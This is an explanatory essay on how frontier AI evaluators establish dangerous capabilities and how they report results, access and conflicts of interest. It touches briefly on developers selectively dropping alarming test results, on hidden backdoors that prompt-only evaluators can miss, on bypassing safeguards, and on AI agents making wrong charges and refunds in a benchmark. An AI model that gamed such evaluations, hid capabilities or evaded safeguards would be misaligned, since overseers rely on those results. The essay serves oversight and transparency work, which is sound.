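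A statement that evaluators "cannot rule out" a capability describes the evidence, and it can result from a strong model or a weak test. OpenAI said it of Astra because the scores were high. METR said much the same of o1-preview, although that model scored no better than public models. A reader therefore needs to know which of the two causes led to the statement.

A few days of testing and some worrying results are enough to conclude that an ability can't be ruled out. Establishing that Astra had the ability took OpenAI another 25 days and the work on real software described above, and ruling it out would have required all seven premises for inability. A developer that treats "cannot rule out" as "not reached" can keep going without safeguards for as long as the question stays open. OpenAI did better, and on 7 August it was already monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and pausing work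 on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. If Astra had turned out to be weaker than feared, these precautions would only have caused some delay.

One reasonable objection to making this the rule is that no test excludes every untried setup, so a cautious enough developer would have to treat every strong model as above every threshold. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. The best answer is to decide in advance which results would count as ruling out the ability. OpenAI evidently thinks this can be done, since it had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, one below Critical. But neither its August nor its September announcement gives a result that would have ruled out the ability in Astra.

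METR anticipated some of this in its protocol. It suggested that when a model reaches a level of concern, the right response is often to pause and build better tests before taking expensive measures. It also warned that the developer would then be under pressure to build tests that give the result it wants. OpenAI built a new test during those weeks, and the result obliged it to restrict its own product. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI designed the test to get the result it wanted, though a model's reputation for being dangerous also attracts attention.

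The published evidence doesn't fully cover the definition. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems with no human intervention. OpenAI reports successes against V8, one browser and one operating system, and writes in its summary that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. This evidence shows that Astra can succeed against some hardened systems, but it is OpenAI's judgement that it can do so against many. The evidence is enough to justify a precaution, but not to compare Astra with another company's model.

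### Conclusions about "AI" from one older model

Researchers outside the companies often omit the premises about versions, tools and elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, an audit that first appeared in May 2026, measured how common this is. The figures here come from its September revision. The audit searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for titles from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303. A language model then picked out the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

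For each paper, the audit compared the most capable model tested with the most capable one publicly available when the researchers ran their test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers it could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was widening by about 4 points a year.

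The direction of this result is secure, but its size is uncertain. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with usable full text gave the date of their tests, and for the rest the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the assumed delay is a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rises to 14.84. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, because medical researchers give dates much more often than researchers who test coding.

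About 52.5 per cent of the abstracts (interval 47.3 to 57.9 per cent) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. The audit estimated this share from a language model's labels, corrected using 231 papers coded by two people. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23 per cent a year. Many papers also left out details readers would need to narrow the claim. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 per cent stated anywhere in the full text whether that mode was on.

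The audit didn't rerun any of the studies, so it doesn't show that their conclusions are wrong. How much the lag matters depends on what a paper found. If an old model passed a test fairly, at least one AI system can do the task, and newer ones very probably can too. If the old model failed, we can conclude almost nothing about AI in general. For example, a study in which GPT-4o mini did badly at diagnosis without tools or web search supports a conclusion about that model under those conditions, but not the claim that AI fails at diagnosis.

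The audit found no evidence that papers reporting failures had picked especially old models. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in papers with positive ones, but the interval, from 0.79 closer to 0.20 further away, includes zero. The lag seems to be common across the field, perhaps because of slow publication or the price of the best models. The audit didn't separate these causes.

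### When two scores can be compared

A difference between two scores reflects a difference between two models only if everything else that affects the score stayed the same, or if someone measured the effect of what changed. This includes the tasks and their version, the grader, the scaffold, the tools, the inference budget, the safeguards, and the rules for refusals and cheating. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, for example, METR allowed up to 16 million tokens per task, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and warned that it had also changed the set of tasks since its earlier measurements.

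*Frontier Lag* gives a rough idea of how much the setup can affect a score. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine successive downgrades, such as a weaker model, a poorer scaffold and no tools, to reach 9.9 per cent. The final figure is only an illustration, because just three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those three also involved a change of model.

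The most dependable remedy is to run the old model again under the new conditions. The charity's first agent repaired 70 per cent of 60 bug reports. Suppose a newer one repairs 160 of 200 different reports, or 80 per cent, an apparent gain of ten points. If the old agent, with the new scaffold and budget, repairs 152 of the same 200, or 76 per cent, then six of those points came from the tasks and the setup and only four from the model. If 18 reports were repaired only by the new agent and 10 only by the old one, the paired interval for the four-point difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the charity can't be sure that the new model is better. Providers withdraw old models, so a team should do this rerun while the old model is still available.

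Contamination also gets worse as a test ages, so a new model can outscore an old one without being more capable. Scores at the ceiling cannot be used to compare models either. A successor to Astra could be far better at writing exploits and still only match Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

An index such as Epoch AI's can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both sets. Epoch AI warns that only the differences between the index's values are meaningful, that a model specialised in a narrow field may get a low value despite being very capable in that field, and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. The index is therefore suitable for following a trend or measuring how far some models lag behind others, but it can't show that a model is below a threshold for one dangerous skill.

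A comparison can support a conclusion even when the conditions differ, if every difference favors the model that scored lower. If a new model beats an old one despite having half the budget and a plainer scaffold, it is very probably better.

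## What to report, to whom, and what to withhold

Readers usually have to rely on the evaluators' report to learn the conditions under which a score was obtained. They also need enough detail to judge whether the conclusion follows from the score.

### What a usable report contains

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested and how it differs from the released one | Training after the test can add abilities. |
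| Access | Who ran the test, through which interface, and with which safeguards on | A refusal can look like inability. |
| Tasks | Their number and source, an example, and how the team chose any subset | Readers can judge whether the tasks require the ability. |
| Elicitation effort | Hours, methods and the skills of the team | A low score means little after a brief search. |
| Inference budget | Tokens, money and time per attempt, and how many runs hit the limit | The model may have needed more. |
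| Attempts | Runs per task and the rule for combining them | The same runs can give 10 per cent under one rule and 100 under another. |
| Setups tried | All of them, with the scores of the discarded ones | The best of many scores is partly luck. |
| Exclusions | Every run the team dropped or repeated, and the score without those changes | Selective exclusions can move a score either way. |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and which sources of variation it covers | A small gap may be chance. |
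| Deviations | Each change to the plan, its date and its effect | Readers can see which choices came after the data. |
| Decisive result | The score that would have changed the conclusion | Otherwise any score might have led to the same conclusion. |

Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer that tested only an earlier version of a model should also estimate how that version's capabilities differ from those of the released one. It is best to publish results both with and without safeguards, since some models have scored higher with safeguards on. The training that removed those models' refusals may also have weakened their capabilities.

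The standard also includes three items that are easy to forget: a forecast of the model's near-term performance, any notable disagreement about the results, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The last item matters because a safety team that gets its results the night before a launch will struggle to delay it.

All of this belongs in one document. A developer gets no credit under STREAM for facts that appear only in a benchmark's original paper, because readers would have to look up each benchmark and could miss changes the developer made to it.

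### A vague sentence and a better version

An invented system card might contain this sentence:

> We tested the model extensively on challenging internal cybersecurity tasks and found that it remains below our threshold for concern.

"Extensively" could mean two months or two afternoons, and "below" could mean by one task or by fifty. The developer could write this instead:

> From 4 to 22 May, five of our engineers tested checkpoint 0502, which had no refusal training, with the misuse filters off. The released version had another week of training and scored within two points of this checkpoint on our development tasks. The agent had to break into 62 practice servers that we built and have never published. We spent 300 hours trying 14 combinations of prompt and scaffold on 40 other servers and kept the best; all 14 scores are in the appendix. A second team spent 80 hours trying to improve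 on it and gained three points. In the final test, the agent had three attempts per server, with 20 million tokens each, and we counted a server as solved if any attempt succeeded. Nine attempts ran out of tokens. We excluded two servers that kept crashing. The agent solved 12 of the other 60, or 20 per cent (the 95 per cent interval is 12 to 32 and reflects uncertainty from the choice of servers). Counting both excluded servers as solved would raise the upper end to 34. An outside institute holds our plan, which we changed once, doubling the token budget before the final test. Under the plan, we would have added safeguards if the upper end had reached 40, which takes 17 solved servers. We therefore treat this model as below the threshold until we retest it in August.

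This version is more than ten times as long, but the team would already have every fact in it. It lets readers make specific objections, such as that real servers have defenders or that three attempts are too few, and gives an attacker almost no useful information.

### The reporting standards

STREAM came out in August 2025, after its designers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the criterion in full earns one.

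STREAM gives an example of how to report a threshold, in which an imaginary developer gives a model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. The developer decides beforehand that a score below 60 per cent, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for that ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

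STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, although most of its criteria would suit other subjects. It measures the quality of the reporting rather than the quality of the test, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test.

*Evaluation Cards* presents software that collects published results from existing databases, so nobody has to fill in a new form. It flags missing settings, thin documentation and scores that differ between sources. It also shows who reported each score and traces the score to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500. Researchers can see the individual settings, while policymakers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The software gives no grades and can't recover unpublished information,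 such as why a team dropped a prompt.

Several other schemes have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format meant to make evaluations more reproducible, accessible and accountable. Eval Factsheets (2025) is a structured form for documenting an evaluation. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, STREAM is the better checklist because its criteria cover the link between a score and a decision.

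In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to publish confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

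Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this is not enough for agents. Suppose two agents both succeed 70 per cent of the time. One always fails on the same tasks, so a buyer can give those to a person. The other fails on different tasks each time, so the buyer has to check everything. The researchers want reports to include how much results vary between runs of the same task, how results change when the instructions are reworded, and how serious the failures are. They also found in transcripts from a customer-service benchmark that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores didn't show. The researchers are promoting their own measures, but reporting the variation between runs takes little extra work for any team that has already repeated its tasks.

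There is less guidance on agent tests than on question sets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes agent tests, red teaming and the interpretation of results from its guide, but notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

### How published reports score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They counted 23 criteria instead of STREAM's 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

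Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly for at least one test, and eight of those fully. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full description of the elicitation, or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

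One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer, so o3 looked no better. When the test's designers later used their recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result.

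Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so adding a human baseline can also mislead readers.

The study's three authors also helped write STREAM, and some of the scoring required judgement. They had two people score most tests independently, settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average developer's report was probably worse. The reports came out before STREAM and are now over a year old, so they are a baseline for later progress. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

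*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results in less depth. It examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. Of the 50,461 groups, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, and 95.6 per cent lacked the limit on output tokens. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries gave 16.6 per cent of them.

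These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is, because a setting can appear in the original report and get lost before it reaches the database. The same applies to the finding that the median benchmark had 3 of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7 per cent). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the main source for that documentation, so the median benchmark had no record there, however well its designers had documented it.

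The lack of independent checks is more worrying. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold. Some of those differences will be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but someone who reads only one report can't see any of them.

### Selective reporting

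A report whose numbers are all correct can still mislead if the developer ran other tests and left them out. The best-known evidence is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) by Singh and colleagues, about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to publish. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the analysis. It replied that it invites every developer to submit models, and that it isn't treating a company unfairly when another chooses to submit more.

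That reply addresses fairness between companies but not the accuracy of the score. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Fresh votes on the released version would remove this bias, as fresh test tasks do in other evaluations.

STREAM cites the study but treats such behaviour in safety tests as a future possibility. It lists two related practices. One is comparing a new model with competitors' outdated scores. The other is publishing only results with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

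In safety testing, a developer would be tempted to leave out high scores. If it runs ten tests on a harmless model, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one alarm. Somebody will be able to give a sensible-sounding reason for dropping that test. A registered list of tests would let readers see that one was missing. The developer could still argue that the alarm was false, but it would have to do so in public.

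### What goes to whom

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of the AAIMES Network, a government network, recommends openness by default. It distinguishes between sharing with the public, with trusted bodies and with the developer. Other evaluators need a fourth arrangement, because they may want to repeat the work.

| Audience | What they should get | What to hold back |
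|---|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, methods, results, uncertainty, limits and conflicts of interest, with a redacted example | Dangerous answers, working attack methods and most test tasks |
| Regulators and government institutes | The public report plus the sensitive evidence behind it, under security controls | Details they don't need for their decision |
| The developer | Full findings, including the weaknesses it has to fix | Tasks that the evaluators will use again |
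| Other evaluators | Code, settings, transcripts and, after vetting, the tasks | The developer's trade secrets and hazardous detail they have no need for |

Some of these aims conflict. A developer often needs the transcript to fix a weakness, but the transcript reveals the task. The evaluators can share the transcript and retire the task, but then they have to keep writing new ones.

Holding back part of a test also lets evaluators check for contamination, as it did for FrontierMath. Suppose the charity publishes 50 of its 200 bug reports, chosen at random, and a later model repairs 90 per cent of those but only 78 per cent of the 150 private ones. The interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 1 to 23 points, so the model may well have seen the published reports in training. The AAIMES Network notes that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold, but argues that they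 need to withhold a large share because developers can use published tasks to generate similar training material.

The dispute over hazardous detail is harder to settle. In biology, the questions and model answers may contain instructions for making a weapon, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help people repeat it. But withholding this material prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in the test. A developer could also cite security to avoid embarrassment. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details partly because the methods are commercially valuable.

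As a compromise, STREAM lets the developer give the sensitive part to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. This is reasonable if the statement is specific. For example, "Two of our virologists read all 33 questions and consider about 20 relevant to the threat" is much more informative than "We reviewed the evaluation", and it doesn't reveal any of the questions. Publishing one redacted question also carries little risk.

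Much of what developers leave out isn't hazardous. The number of tasks, the hours of elicitation, the token budget and the confidence interval wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A developer that withholds these details for security reasons should have to explain how publishing them could do harm.

### Three levels of access for outsiders

The strength of an outside evaluator's report depends on what the developer let the evaluator do. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL), each including the one before.

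| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Query it, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its reasoning | Fine-tune it on any data and see the probability of each token | Read and change its internal signals and set custom training goals |
| Information | The system prompt, excluded training topics, how safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | Detailed internal test methods and tool settings | Full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
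| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, when release depends on the result |

Deeper access makes some measurements much more efficient. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an evaluator at AL1 has to ask the question about 81 times to estimate that chance to within 10 percentage points. At AL2, the evaluator can often read the probability directly. Reading probabilities helps much less with agents, because their success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the environment responds. For agents, the main benefit of AL2 is that the evaluator can fine-tune the model.

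The risks also rise with each level. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and leaked notes on bypassing safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts and using secure rooms. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies and AL3 more speculative, since they found no case of outsiders trying it on a closed model.

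Even AL1 includes more time than some outside evaluators have had. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More information can partly make up for a short schedule because evaluators don't have to work out the basics themselves, but only if they have time to read it. Charnock and colleagues also point out that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, an evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a hidden backdoor even with the full training data.

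### Conflicts of interest

Developers test their own products, and outside evaluators often depend on them for access. Even without editing a critical report, a company can influence the next one by inviting a different evaluator. The AAIMES Network therefore asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A useful disclosure covers who paid, who chose the tests, whether the evaluators own shares in the company or hope for more work from it, and whether the company could edit, delay or block the report.

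Confidentiality agreements protect trade secrets and make deeper access possible, but a broad one can stop an evaluator from publishing a disagreement with the company. The evaluator and the company could agree beforehand that the company may remove specific secrets but not conclusions, and that the report will mark each removal.

Outsiders also need to know whether their results match the company's own. METR once obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is better than nothing, but METR couldn't check it without seeing those results.

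### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The code doesn't define appropriate access in detail. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum that would satisfy it, but their reading doesn't bind the European Commission.

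The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore has reason to keep its plans, logs and discarded results even if it never publishes them.

Illinois has its own law on audits, SB 315. Readers of an audit should check what the auditor did, because an auditor can confirm without running any tests that a company followed its own testing procedure. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the procedure was good enough.

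In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see models during development and read internal results that visitors never get, which would address the main complaints about short, shallow access. But they would work every day alongside the people whose work they are assessing, under the company's confidentiality rules. These promises are voluntary, so their value depends on the contracts. Each company should publish who selects and pays the evaluators, which models and records they can see, and whether they can report a concern to a regulator or the public without the company's permission.
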